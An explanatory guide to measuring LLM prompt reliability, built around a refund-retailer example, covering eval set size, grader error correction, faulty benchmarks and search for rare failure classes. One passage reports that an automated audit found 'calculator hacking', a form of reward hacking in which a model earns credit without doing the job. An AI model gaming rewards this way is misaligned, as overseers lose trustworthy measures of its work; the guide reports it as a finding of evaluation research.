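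Kucia and Gawlik used the generator's default settings, so a set built from carefully chosen dimensions might have come closer. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025) had a more favourable result. It found synthetic questions fairly reliable for tuning search settings when they matched human questions in format and difficulty, but unreliable for ranking the models that write the answers. Bias is one possible reason for the unreliable rankings. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (2025) found that synthetic test collections often overrated systems built on language models, and that GPT-4 as a grader favoured systems and queries similar to its own output.

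Hamel.dev also warns against relying on synthetic data for specialised documents, less common languages and user groups that models represent poorly. A team without production data can sometimes use real requests from a public dataset instead. OpenAI found that failure rates on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, predicted its production rates surprisingly well. Public conversations are more useful to the maker of a general chatbot than to a retailer with its own refund policy.

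### More cases or more trials

With a fixed budget of runs, a team can test many cases once or fewer cases several times. For n cases with K trials each, the variance of the average pass rate is:

variance = between-case variance / n + average within-case variance / (nK)

The between-case variance measures how much the cases differ in their probability of passing. The within-case variance comes from the model's inconsistency across repeated runs of the same case. For a case that passes with probability p, it is p(1 − p), which is zero if the case always passes or always fails.

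Suppose 84% of the retailer's cases always pass, 12% pass half the time and 4% never pass. The average pass rate is 90%, the between-case variance is 0.06, and the average within-case variance is 0.12 × 0.25 = 0.03. The retailer can do at most 600 runs.

| Cases | Trials per case | Standard error of the pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 1 | 1.2 percentage points |
| 200 | 3 | 1.9 percentage points |
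| 60 | 10 | 3.2 percentage points |

Even with unlimited trials, 200 cases would leave a standard error of 1.7 points, because repetition reduces only the second term. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives from a similar formula that one trial per case is always best if new cases take no effort to obtain. On the knowledge test MMLU, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found that running every question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a plan that added questions first.

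New cases usually cost money, because a person has to label them. The most efficient number of trials per case is then roughly √[(within-case variance ÷ between-case variance) × (cost of a new case ÷ cost of a trial)]. If labelling a case costs $2 and a trial costs 2 cents, the retailer should run each case about seven times.

Repeating trials is also more useful when two prompts are compared on the same cases, because the pairing already cancels much of the difference in difficulty between cases. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared pairs of models and found that variation between a model's answers to the same question usually contributed more noise than the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a paired comparison with one answer per problem could detect a difference of about eight points. Averaging over repeated answers reduced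 the detectable difference to between two and four points. Two versions of one prompt are probably more alike than two models, so repetition may help even more when comparing prompts.

A team may also care only about a fixed set of cases, such as its regression set. Running each case once can then give the right score, but it doesn't show whether another run would give the same result. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) suggests repeating only some of the cases. Its example runs 880 coding tasks once, reruns a random 220 of them, and uses the disagreements to set the width of the confidence interval. On the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, this approach gave narrower intervals for 15 of 16 model configurations than sampling the planned runs at random, with 1,100 runs in both cases.

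Lowering the temperature isn't a good substitute for running each case several times. It changes the system under test, and Miller shows that it can turn within-case variance into between-case variance. If the cases' pass probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and temperature zero makes each case always pass or always fail, the between-case variance triples.

### Weighting the results by traffic

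A random sample of 1,200 refund requests would contain about one gift-card request. To learn how a prompt handles gift-card requests, the retailer can build a stratified set by dividing requests into kinds and sampling each kind separately. Suppose it tests an early prompt on 400 real requests of each kind.

| Kind of request | Share of traffic | Failures in 400 cases | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
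| Ordinary returns | 95% | 4 | 1% |
| Faulty goods | 4.9% | 20 | 5% |
| Part payment by gift card | 0.1% | 80 | 20% |

The prompt fails on 8.7% of the set. Weighting the results by traffic, as in Zhao's sum, gives an estimated failure rate of about 1.2% in real use.

With the equal split, the weighted estimate has a standard error of about 0.5 percentage points, compared with 0.3 for a random sample of 1,200, because only 400 cases measure the ordinary returns that dominate the total. A textbook rule makes each group's sample proportional to its share of traffic times the standard deviation of its results. But the team has to estimate those standard deviations first, and *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that estimates from a small pilot can make the rule less efficient than a balanced split.

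Reweighting corrects the proportions of each kind of request but not the choice of cases within each kind. If the 400 gift-card cases were synthetic, multiplying their failure rate by 0.1% wouldn't make them representative of real gift-card requests.

### When the mix is uncertain

The mix of requests can matter as much as the choice of model. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (HIP-LLM) reports that GPT-4o scored 90.9% on a set of yes/no reading questions and 55.2% on a set of school reading exams. A user whose work was 90% like the first set and 10% like the second would see a success rate of 87.3%, while an even mix would give 73.1%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 90% and 84%, the same change would lower the rate only from 89.4% to 87%. GPT-4o's 55.2% may be wrong, because it ranks above two models that scored over 80%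 on those exams in the study's plots, but the weighting works the same way whatever the true score.

HIP-LLM groups related kinds of task into domains, such as coding and reading. It assumes that success rates are similar within a domain and independent between domains. The estimate for a kind of task with few test results therefore also uses results from others in its domain, which statisticians call partial pooling. Suppose the retailer's refund types pass 95% of the time on average, and the model gives that average the weight of 30 test cases. If 8 of 10 gift-card cases pass, the pooled estimate is (8 + 0.95 × 30) / (10 + 30), or 91%. If 800 of 1,000 pass, the estimate is 80%, because the 1,000 results have much more weight than the average. Pooling makes estimates from small samples more stable, but it can hide a type of request that fails unusually often.

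The full method starts from the assessor's prior beliefs and estimates the average and its weight from the data. Because people rarely hold precise beliefs about these values, HIP-LLM accepts ranges, such as an expected success rate of 80% to 90% that counts as much as 30 to 100 observations. It repeats the calculation for many settings within those ranges and reports the lowest and highest results. It then combines the success rates for each kind of task into a rate for each domain, and the domain rates into an overall rate, using their shares of the traffic.

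In principle those shares can also be probability distributions, but HIP-LLM's theorems on long failure-free runs treat them as fixed, and the paper calls its handling of an uncertain mix simplified. HIP-LLM tests that handling in a simulation that changes the true shares by up to 20%. With the larger samples, its estimate was further from the truth when it used the correct mix than when it used shares based on the size of each dataset, so the simulation doesn't show how much error a wrong mix adds.

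More simply, the retailer can recalculate its estimate for every traffic mix it considers plausible. If gift-card requests rose from 0.1% to 5% of traffic and ordinary returns fell by the same amount, the early prompt's failure rate would rise from 1.2% to 2.1%. Whether the retailer could keep a promise to stay below 2% would therefore depend on the share of gift-card requests.

### Keeping the set usable

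As an eval set grows, it accumulates near-duplicates, which give some failures extra weight. *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026) uses similarity filters to remove near-duplicates from synthetic data. The retailer shouldn't filter a random production sample this way, because if 200 customers ask almost the same question, that repetition is part of the operational profile.

Duplicates also cause trouble when they are split between the eval set and the held-out set, because a team that fixes one copy has also prepared for the other. All cases from one template, customer or conversation should therefore go into the same set. Held-out cases can also leak into the prompt. Someone may copy one as a worked example, and the model can then pass that case by repeating the answer. Before each release, the team can search the prompt and every file in the skill's folder for distinctive phrases from held-out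 cases. The search won't catch paraphrases, so it helps to set aside a separate group of cases for examples.

Other cases become outdated. If the retailer extends its return period from 30 days to 45, "refuse" becomes the wrong answer for the kettle returned after 31 days, and a correct prompt will fail the test. Code can recalculate the answers for cases generated from templates, but a person has to find and correct the hand-written ones. This is easier if each case is labelled with its source, the date and the policy rule it tests. Somebody also has to be responsible for the work. At Anthropic, a dedicated team maintains the testing infrastructure, while product teams and subject experts write most of the cases.

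After any change to the set, new scores can't be compared directly with earlier ones. Suppose a prompt passes 180 of 200 cases, and the retailer adds 50 hard ones, of which it passes 20. Its pass rate drops from 90% to 80%, although the prompt hasn't changed. Hamel.dev describes this as normal and suggests following long-term progress with product measures, such as how many customers leave. To compare prompts directly, the retailer can number each version of the set and rerun the old prompt on the new version.

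## How grading errors limit what can be measured

A grader can raise a false alarm by failing a good output, or miss a failure by passing a bad one. Sensitivity is the share of real failures that the grader catches, and specificity is the share of good outputs that it passes. In an example from hamel.dev, people find 10 failures and the grader catches eight of them, so its sensitivity is 80%. If it passes 95 of 100 good outputs, its specificity is 95% and its false-alarm rate is 5%. Some papers treat a correct answer as the thing to detect, which swaps the meanings of the two terms.

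### How code, models and people err

Grading code applies the same rule every time, so it marks a correct answer wrong when the answer takes a form that the rule's author didn't expect. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because its answer key had the equivalent √6P/18.

A grader also misses faults it doesn't check for. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) planted faults in records of AI agents doing clinical tasks. The benchmark's own grader caught 91% of the faults but passed all 38 runs that skipped a laboratory check.

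Model graders can handle varied wording, but they are often too lenient. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models grade feedback on 366 faulty student programs. The models typically passed more than 96% of the valid feedback and caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a grader with those rates would agree with human experts about 91% of the time. A grader that passed everything would agree about 92.5% of the time, so overall agreement is a poor measure of a grader.

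Using several graders helped only a little. A majority vote of the 14 models caught 19% of the invalid feedback. Rejecting any feedback that at least four models rejected raised this to 31%.

Other model graders are too strict. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (Liu, Wu and Fang, 2026) examined a grader that a company was already using to check database queries. The grader, GPT-4o mini, rejected 77% of the good queries in a test set drawn mostly from queries it had flagged. It often marked the valid income codes "E" and "z" as errors because it treated A to D as the only codes. Four rewritten prompts cut this false-alarm rate to 4–11%, but raised the share of failures it missed from 14% to 58–74%.

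Grading with a stronger model worked better than writing a new prompt. On a random sample of 200 queries, GPT-4o mini's agreement with people was 0.42 and Qwen3.6-27B's was 0.94, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

People also make mistakes when labelling. When an independent annotator relabelled the 234 queries in the first test set, 4.3% of the labels differed from those Liu and a colleague had agreed on. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that errors in human labels carry over into a grader's measured sensitivity and false-alarm rate. For example, a grader that repeated all the mistakes in an expert's labels would appear to make none when tested against them.

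### Validating a model grader

hamel.dev recommends a separate model grader for each error class, validated on 100 to 200 expert labels. Suppose the refund retailer wants a grader to catch refusals that don't name the rule applied. The head of customer service labels 200 replies as pass or fail, and the team splits them into three sets.

| Set | Share that hamel.dev recommends | Retailer's replies | Use |
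|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 10–20% | 30 | Show the grader what passes and fails, in its prompt |
| Development | 40–45% | 90 | Compare the grader with the expert and revise its prompt |
| Test | 40–45% | 80 | Measure sensitivity and specificity once, at the end |

The team reads the disagreements in the development set before changing anything. A disagreement may arise because the grader lacks information it needs, its instructions are vague, or the expert mislabelled the reply. Anthropic also suggests letting the grader answer "Unknown" when it has too little information, so that it doesn't invent a reason for a verdict.

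hamel.dev recommends 30 to 50 passes and as many failures in both the development and test sets. The team will probably have to search for failures to reach that number. This doesn't distort the results in itself, because sensitivity depends only on the failures and specificity only on the good replies. But the failures should be typical ones. If the team finds them by looking through the grader's own alarms, it will leave out the failures that the grader misses.

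Suppose the finished grader catches 36 of the 40 failures in the test set and passes 38 of the 40 good replies. Its measured sensitivity is 90%, with a 95% interval from 77% to 96%. Its measured specificity is 95%, with an interval from 83% to 99%.

### Correcting the measured failure rate

Now suppose the retailer runs this grader on 1,000 new replies, of which 100 are real failures. The grader catches 90 of them and raises 45 false alarms on the 900 good replies, so it reports a failure rate of 13.5% instead of 10%. A standard formula corrects this:

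true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the retailer, this gives (0.135 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.085 / 0.85, or 10%. The formula is derived from the observed rate, which is the sum of the failures caught and the false alarms: sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate). *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits it to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

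The corrected rate is less certain than it looks, because the team has only estimated the grader's sensitivity and specificity. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include this uncertainty in the confidence interval. In its simplest form, with failure as the event to detect, the calculation is:

standard error = √[o(1 − o)/n + (1 − t)² × spec(1 − spec)/g + t² × sens(1 − sens)/f] / (sens + spec − 1)

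Here o is the observed rate, t is the corrected rate and n is the number of replies the grader has graded. The grader's test set contains g good replies and f failures. The retailer's standard error is 3.9 percentage points, so the 95% interval for its failure rate runs from about 2% to 18%. With a perfect grader, the interval would have been 8% to 12%.

Most of the extra uncertainty comes from testing specificity on only 40 good replies. With 400, the interval would narrow to about 6–14%. Lee and colleagues recommend a small pilot to find out which kind of label would narrow the interval most.

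If the retailer ignored the grader and had its expert label 80 random replies, the interval would be roughly 3% to 17%, slightly narrower than the corrected one. Lee and colleagues found the same problem on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. None of the seven graders they tested was accurate enough for the correction to beat using the human labels directly. GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

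*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction on a larger scale. GPT-5.4 judged whether the two items in each of 65,704 pairs, taken from reviews of scientific papers, were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, it had correctly classified 61 of the 70 similar ones and 91 of the 94 others. The study reran its calculation 10,000 times with resampled papers and error rates, so its intervals reflected both sources of uncertainty. Its main assumption, which it acknowledged, was that GPT-5.4's error rates were the same across all the pairs.

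Assuming that a grader has the same error rates on two systems can badly distort a comparison between them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models on biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but raw grades from one model grader, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Applying the same correction to both models put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. The grader was little better than chance on Gemma's answers and considerably better on Qwen's, so one set of error rates couldn't describe both.

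Fiedler therefore recommends measuring the grader's error rates separately for each system. The retailer should label replies from both versions of its prompt, especially if the new version changes how the model writes explanations. Fiedler got better results from the PPI++ method, which adjusts the average of a system's human labels using the difference between the grader's results on the labelled outputs and on the rest. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but its 14.9-point gap was three times too large. Lee and colleagues warn that such methods become biased if failures are more common among the labelled outputs than in the test, as they would be in the retailer's half-and-half set.

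### What happens at one error in 100,000

Suppose the retailer tests its prompt on 300,000 requests, roughly the number needed to support a claim of one error in 100,000. If the prompt fails at exactly that rate, the test should produce three failures. A grader with 70% sensitivity and a 0.1% false-alarm rate would give these results on average.

| | Grader raises an alarm | Grader passes the output |
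|---|---|---|
| **Real failures** | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| **Good outputs** | 300 | 299,697 |

The observed failure rate is about 0.1%, a hundred times the true rate. The correction formula can't recover the true rate from this measurement. Even if the retailer knew the false-alarm rate exactly, the number of false alarms would vary between tests with a standard deviation of about 17, which would hide three real failures. Measuring the false-alarm rate with a standard error of one in 100,000 would also require labeling about ten million good outputs.

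Reviewing every alarm solves this part of the problem. At five minutes each, 302 alarms take about 25 hours to review. With a 5% false-alarm rate, like the refusal grader's, there would be 15,000 alarms, which would take 1,250 hours. The reviewer also has to be very accurate, because wrongly confirming 1% of the 300 false alarms would add three failures and more than double the count. A second reviewer should therefore check every failure that the first one confirms.

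Reviewing alarms doesn't reveal the failures that the grader passed. Suppose the test supports an upper bound of one in 100,000 on the rate of detected failures. If the grader detects only 70% of failures, the bound on all failures is 1/0.7 times as high, or about one in 70,000. At a million requests a month, that is at most about 14 errors instead of 10. If the grader detects only 25%, the bound is one in 25,000. Zhao points out that more observations don't correct a grader's bias.

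The 70% sensitivity is itself an estimate. If it came from catching 28 of 40 failures, its 95% interval runs from 55% to 82%, and at 55% the bound is about one in 55,000. An average can also hide a class of error that the grader never catches. The clinical grader's 91% did not indicate how well it caught skipped laboratory checks, and a refund grader that ignored gift cards could pass any number of gift-card errors without changing the count.

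### Why sensitivity is hard to measure

Finding 40 real failures to measure a grader's sensitivity takes about 400 random requests when a prompt fails 10% of the time, but about four million when it fails once in 100,000. A person would have to check every output. Checking only the outputs the grader flagged would make its sensitivity appear to be 100%, because the failures it missed would never be counted. Checking a sample of the outputs it passed is sound in principle, but if the grader catches 70% of failures, a sample of 1,000 would have only a 0.3% chance of including one it missed.

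The team could measure the grader's sensitivity on failures from earlier versions of the prompt, but these may be easier to catch than the ones that remain. Suppose a grader catches 90 of 100 failures and the team fixes exactly those 90. The grader misses all ten that are left, so its sensitivity falls from 90% during development to zero on the finished prompt. Real fixes are less selective, but any team that relies on one grader to find failures will tend to leave behind the ones that grader misses.

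The team can also plant errors by introducing one mistake into each of a set of outputs that it knows are good, then counting how many the grader catches. For the retailer, this might mean changing "approve" to "refuse" or moving a delivery date by a day. The untouched outputs should go through the grader too, because otherwise a grader that failed everything would get a perfect score. *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, planted 120 defects and counted one as caught only if the grader flagged the altered step and passed the original.

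Planting errors is a good way to find what a grader misses. In the clinical study, it revealed that the benchmark's grader ignored skipped laboratory checks. A separate rule-based checker then examined 587 unaltered runs that the grader had passed and found skipped checks in nine. In those runs, the agents were right not to place an order, but they hadn't looked up the laboratory result needed to justify that decision.

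A high score on planted errors is much weaker evidence than a high score on real ones, because real mistakes are often harder to spot. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tested a checking system by planting eight kinds of error in correct answers to database questions. The system's four code checks stopped every planted error of the kinds they covered, and its model-based checks stopped 70% to 90%. The system stopped only 43.7% of the wrong answers that the model produced on its own.

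Planted errors can also make the worse grader look better. In *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), a simple classifier based on word frequencies beat GPT-4.1 by 17.6 points on planted failures but did worse on natural ones, and the two differences cancelled out across the whole test. Within one domain, the wording of a step helped identify planted failures but not natural ones. The retailer can therefore use planted errors to reject a poor grader, but it shouldn't use the catch rate on them as the sensitivity in a claim of one error in 100,000.

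### When the eval is wrong

Faults in a test can lower a model's score. CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers using the papers' code and data. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on it and later 95%. According to *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, by the benchmark's developers, 36 of those 53 points came from running the model in Claude Code instead of the developers' own agent software. The other 17 came from marking eight answers correct after manual review and removing one task that had become impossible because a dataset was no longer online.

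The developers had run each task three times and accepted answers within a range predicted from the results. When all three runs gave the same number, the range contained only that number, so rounded answers were rejected. Anthropic describes a grader that required 96.124991… and rejected 96.12. Nobody had noticed these grading errors when the best agents scored about 20%, because real failures far outnumbered them.

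Wrong answer keys have a similar effect. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow et al. (2025) cleaned up samples from 15 older benchmarks on which models had stopped improving. They gave each question to several models, inspected every question that at least one model got wrong, and corrected or removed the faulty ones. In most of the benchmarks, faulty questions or answers accounted for more than half of the models' apparent failures.

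The models still made real errors after the clean-up. On most of the benchmarks, no model tested got everything right, though all were current in January 2025. When asked for the second of two events, several models named the first more than 85% of the time. The faulty answer keys had made this kind of error harder to see. Vendrow and colleagues say their count of faulty questions is a minimum, because they didn't inspect questions on which every model agreed with the key.

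In 2026, Ansari and colleagues took a similar approach to six physics benchmarks, with physicists checking the answers. On three of the benchmarks, 148 of the 152 apparent failures they checked were errors in the grading or the questions. On another, the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after corrections, although the higher score covers only 116 of the 202 questions. On these four benchmarks, the physicists checked only questions on which the grader had rejected all of GPT-5.6-Sol's attempts. They could not find wrong answers that the grader had accepted, so the corrected scores may be somewhat too high.

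Such faults are common. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) found major problems in 25.7% of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, though an automated auditor can raise false alarms. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) flagged questions with unusual patterns of right and wrong answers across models. On the benchmark where this worked best, experts confirmed a problem in 84% of the flagged questions. A team can adapt this method by first inspecting the cases that its better prompts fail and its worse prompts pass.

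If 0.1% of the answers in the key for the retailer's 300,000-case test are wrong, the key contains 300 errors. When the model decides one of these cases correctly, the trial is wrongly marked as a failure, and the reviewer can correct the key. When the model makes the same mistake as the key, the trial passes and nobody reviews it.

Shared mistakes are more likely if another model wrote the key. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) had three language models grade 84 items that one classifier had got wrong with high confidence. They repeated the classifier's error in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with an expected 121. Where possible, the retailer should use code to work out the correct decision from its order records, because a bug in that code is less likely to produce the same wrong decision as the model's misreading of a customer's message.

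## How rare error classes are found

An error class that affects one request in 10,000 would cause 100 errors a month for the refund retailer, ten times as many as a target of one in 100,000 allows. But someone who reads 1,000 random traces has only a 9.5% chance of seeing it. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 30,000 traces, or 500 hours of reading at one minute each.

Rare error types are slow to appear even when only failures are sampled. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorted 3,211 failed runs into 26 detailed types. On average, 50 randomly chosen failures included 81% of the types, but it took 500 to reach 95% and 2,000 to reach 99%. If the retailer's prompt fails on 154 requests in a million, collecting 50 failures would take about 325,000 random requests.

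A model can read far more traces than a person. Williams and colleagues found that an automated audit of their replayed conversations would have revealed "calculator hacking", a new form of reward hacking, before OpenAI released GPT-5.1. In reward hacking, a model earns credit without doing the job as intended. They estimated that they could detect new misbehaviours at rates down to about three in 100,000. At that scale, the number of traces matters less than whether the auditing model can detect a failure that nobody has described to it.

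### Choosing which traces to read

If people read the traces, they need a better way to choose them, such as clustering by content. An embedding model converts each trace into a list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar numbers, and an algorithm groups traces whose numbers are close. Someone then reads a few from each group. If gift-card requests form one of 40 groups, reading five traces per group guarantees five gift-card traces, whereas 200 random traces would probably contain none. But only 1% of gift-card requests result in errors, so those five traces have only a 5% chance of including one. Clustering by content also tends to miss errors that occur across many topics. Requests on which the model miscounts the days look like any other returns, so they end up scattered among many groups.

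Another method is to sort traces by response time, length or number of tool calls and read the extremes. This finds conversations in which a customer had to explain the same problem six times, but it misses a wrong refusal given in one short, confident reply. Many slow traces also have nothing wrong with them.

A classifier trained on known failures can score every trace, so that people read only the most suspicious ones. Suppose an error class affects one trace in 10,000, and the classifier flags 80% of those traces and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. About one flagged trace in 126 will then contain the error. Reading 500 flagged traces would reveal about four examples, while 500 random traces would have about a 5% chance of containing at least one. The classifier is much less useful for finding a new error class, because it is trained to flag failures that resemble known ones.

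User feedback can reveal errors that nobody thought to look for, but users don't report errors they don't notice, such as a wrong refusal they assume is correct.

hamel.dev suggests starting with the more exploratory methods, such as random sampling and clustering, and relying more on classifiers and feedback as the team learns what its failures look like.

### Writing requests that provoke failures

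A team can also create difficult requests instead of waiting for them. When random traces reveal few problems, hamel.dev recommends queries that deliberately test the prompt's instructions. The team might test the retailer's rule about final-sale goods with a request about an undamaged kettle in a crushed box. These tests are good at exposing a badly worded rule, but they can't reveal a problem that no one thought to test for.

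Automated search can explore more widely. In *ProbeLLM*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had a model write new questions, find the correct answers with tools such as web search and Python, and use the results to decide what to ask next. Some questions covered neglected topics, while others were small variations on earlier questions. The search favoured questions whose variants often caused failures, but kept trying less-explored ones.

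Failures from existing benchmarks formed between two and six clusters for each of four models, while failures from the search formed between 10 and 19. For Llama 3.1 8B, the number rose from four to 19, even though the clusters held about 240 failures in both cases. The search therefore found more varied failures. But 32% to 50% of the failures it found, depending on the model, fitted no cluster, and a rare error class could easily be among them. Clustering by the question alone mixed different kinds of mistake, so Huang and colleagues added a description of each error before grouping.

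The search requires questions with verifiable answers. Like other tests built to provoke failures, it doesn't measure how often users would encounter them.

### Changing the wording

Metamorphic testing needs no answer key. The team changes a request in a way that should have a known effect on the answer, then compares the answers to the two versions. If a customer says "toaster" instead of "kettle", the refund decision should stay the same. If the delivery date moves from 29 days ago to 31, an ordinary return should change from "approve" to "refuse". A mismatch with the expected effect suggests that at least one answer is wrong.

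In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) ran about 560,000 metamorphic tests on three models. The outputs broke the expected relation in 18% of the tests. They checked more than 900 of these violations by hand and found that 62% were real faults.

In 11% of the tests, the model answered the original question correctly but the comparison still failed. Checking only the original answers against labels would have missed any real faults among these. In another 27%, the original answer was wrong but the comparison passed, so the method missed nearly three-quarters of the wrong original answers. This usually happened because the model made a similar mistake both times. For example, if the refund prompt always counts from the order date, changing "kettle" to "toaster" won't reveal the error.

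The false-alarm rate depends heavily on the change and the task. *LLMORPH* (2026), which describes the software used in these tests, reports rates from 0% to 70%. Some false alarms occur because two different free-text answers can both be acceptable. The retailer avoids this problem because its model gives one of two decisions. But a rewrite can still cause a false alarm by changing the meaning, for example from "arrived damaged" to "is damaged". The team should run the original request several times, because an unstable decision may change without any rewording.

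### How failures concentrate

Failures that look scattered may share one small detail. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, turned nine school maths problems into templates and generated about 100,000 versions of each by changing the names and numbers. In three model-template pairs, one value appeared in most of the failures.

| Model | Value | Share of failures | Share if failures were spread evenly |
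|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 1 as the water part of a sugar-to-water ratio | 86% | 7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2/7 as a fraction | 82% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 35 as the area of a field | 81% | 11% |

The template for gpt-oss-20b asked how many of a juggler's balls were a certain colour, using a fraction that could take 31 values. The model was more than 100 times as likely to fail on problems with 2/7 as on problems with other fractions. For example, it worked out 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24. Qwen made a different mistake, converting a cup of water into 16 teaspoons in a problem that needed no conversion.

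Kim and colleagues had each model answer every problem several times and took the most common answer. Majority voting removes most occasional slips but keeps mistakes the model makes consistently. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of error on one request and 80% on another. With 16 votes, if all the wrong answers agree and a tie counts as a failure, the chance of failure falls to 0.006% on the first request and rises to 99.9% on the second.

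Suppose there are 1,000 requests of the first kind and 20 of the second. Single answers would produce about 116 errors, only 16 of them from the 20 difficult requests. After voting, those 20 requests would account for nearly all the errors, which would make it much easier to see what kind of request causes them.

The experiment also showed this effect. On the juggling template, raising the number of votes from 8 to 24 cut gpt-oss-20b's failure rate from 0.14% to 0.03%, and the remaining failures were more concentrated. On a scale where 0 means failures are spread evenly across a parameter's values, the score for the most uneven parameter rose from 0.69 to 0.90.

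Voting helps with diagnosis here, but a retailer whose customers receive a single answer still has to count the occasional errors. The three pairs in the table are striking examples. Gemini's failures on another template were spread much more evenly, and nine other pairs had no failures to analyse. All three models were fairly small, so stronger ones may not show the same degree of concentration. Kim and colleagues also used the concentration to estimate failure rates with fewer runs.

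### Turning a pattern into a fix

To look for such patterns, the retailer can fill its refund templates with many combinations of values and count the failures for each value. Suppose it runs 12,000 requests, with 1,000 in each of 12 date formats, and finds 60 failures. Of these, 48 involve dates written like 03/04/26, compared with the five expected if failures were spread evenly across the formats. The traces show that the model reads this date as 4 March, while the retailer's customers mean 3 April.

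The team can test this explanation by changing only the date format in the 48 failed requests. If nearly all of them pass when the date reads "3 April 2026", the format is almost certainly the cause. The team could then add "customers write the day before the month" to the prompt, or have code look up the delivery date.

The new cases should include other ambiguous dates, unambiguous ones such as 13/04/26, and a customer who writes the month first. Some should come from new templates and go into the held-out set, to test whether the fix works beyond the original sentence.

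Kim and colleagues suggest using the values that trigger failures as test cases or training data, or to decide where a safeguard is needed. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) warns that changing the prompt may not remove the cause of a failure, which can lie in the model itself. If gpt-oss-20b is unreliable at multiplying by 2/7, giving it a calculator is probably safer than adding a reminder about that fraction.

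Real messages have no labelled slots, so the team first has to record features such as the date format, the payment method and the number of items. With enough features, some will appear linked to failures by chance. If three of five failures share a feature, the team still has to change it and rerun the requests to test whether it causes the failures.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

However well the search goes, some error classes will remain undiscovered. The statistician I. J. Good published a way to estimate their total share in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. The Good-Turing estimate is:

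share of traffic in unseen error classes ≈ classes seen exactly once / traces read

Suppose the retailer reads 1,000 random traces and finds 12 error classes, four of which appear only once. The estimate is then 4/1,000, so about 0.4% of requests, or 4,000 a month, fall into error classes that nobody has seen.

Shuffling the 1,000 traces shows why single sightings are counted. The last trace reveals a new error class only if no other trace contains that class, which is true of four traces. The last trace therefore has a 4 in 1,000 chance of revealing a new class, and the next trace from production has about the same chance.

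*STADS* (2018) applied this estimate to fuzzing, in which a tool generates huge numbers of inputs to find bugs in a program. In fuzzing, the estimate gives the chance that the next input will reveal something new. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026) point out in *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* that a release decision should instead be based on a sample of what users encounter. The retailer therefore needs random production traces for this calculation, not stress tests or traces picked by a classifier.

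Teams also can't use bug reports to estimate how common an error is if they merge duplicates. An error that affected 500 customers would appear once in the list and look as rare as one that affected a single customer.

The estimate also assumes that the traces are independent, that the reader notices every error and that the error classes have clear boundaries. If the reader decides that the four single errors belong to two classes, each seen twice, the estimate drops from 0.4% to zero. The estimate applies only to the version of the prompt that produced the traces.

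### How uncertain the estimate is

Four single sightings could plausibly occur by chance when the expected number is anywhere from about one to ten, so the true share might be anything from 0.1% to 1%. The general guarantees are much weaker because they allow for any distribution of classes. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) gives a worst-case squared error of about 0.61/n for n traces, or a typical error of 2.5 percentage points for 1,000 traces. A formula quoted in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) guarantees with 95% confidence only that the error is below about 16 percentage points.

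The estimate, which Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas call an upper bound, is an upper bound only on average. In their simulation of 20 equally common bugs, the estimate after 25 encounters equaled or exceeded the true value only 53% of the time.

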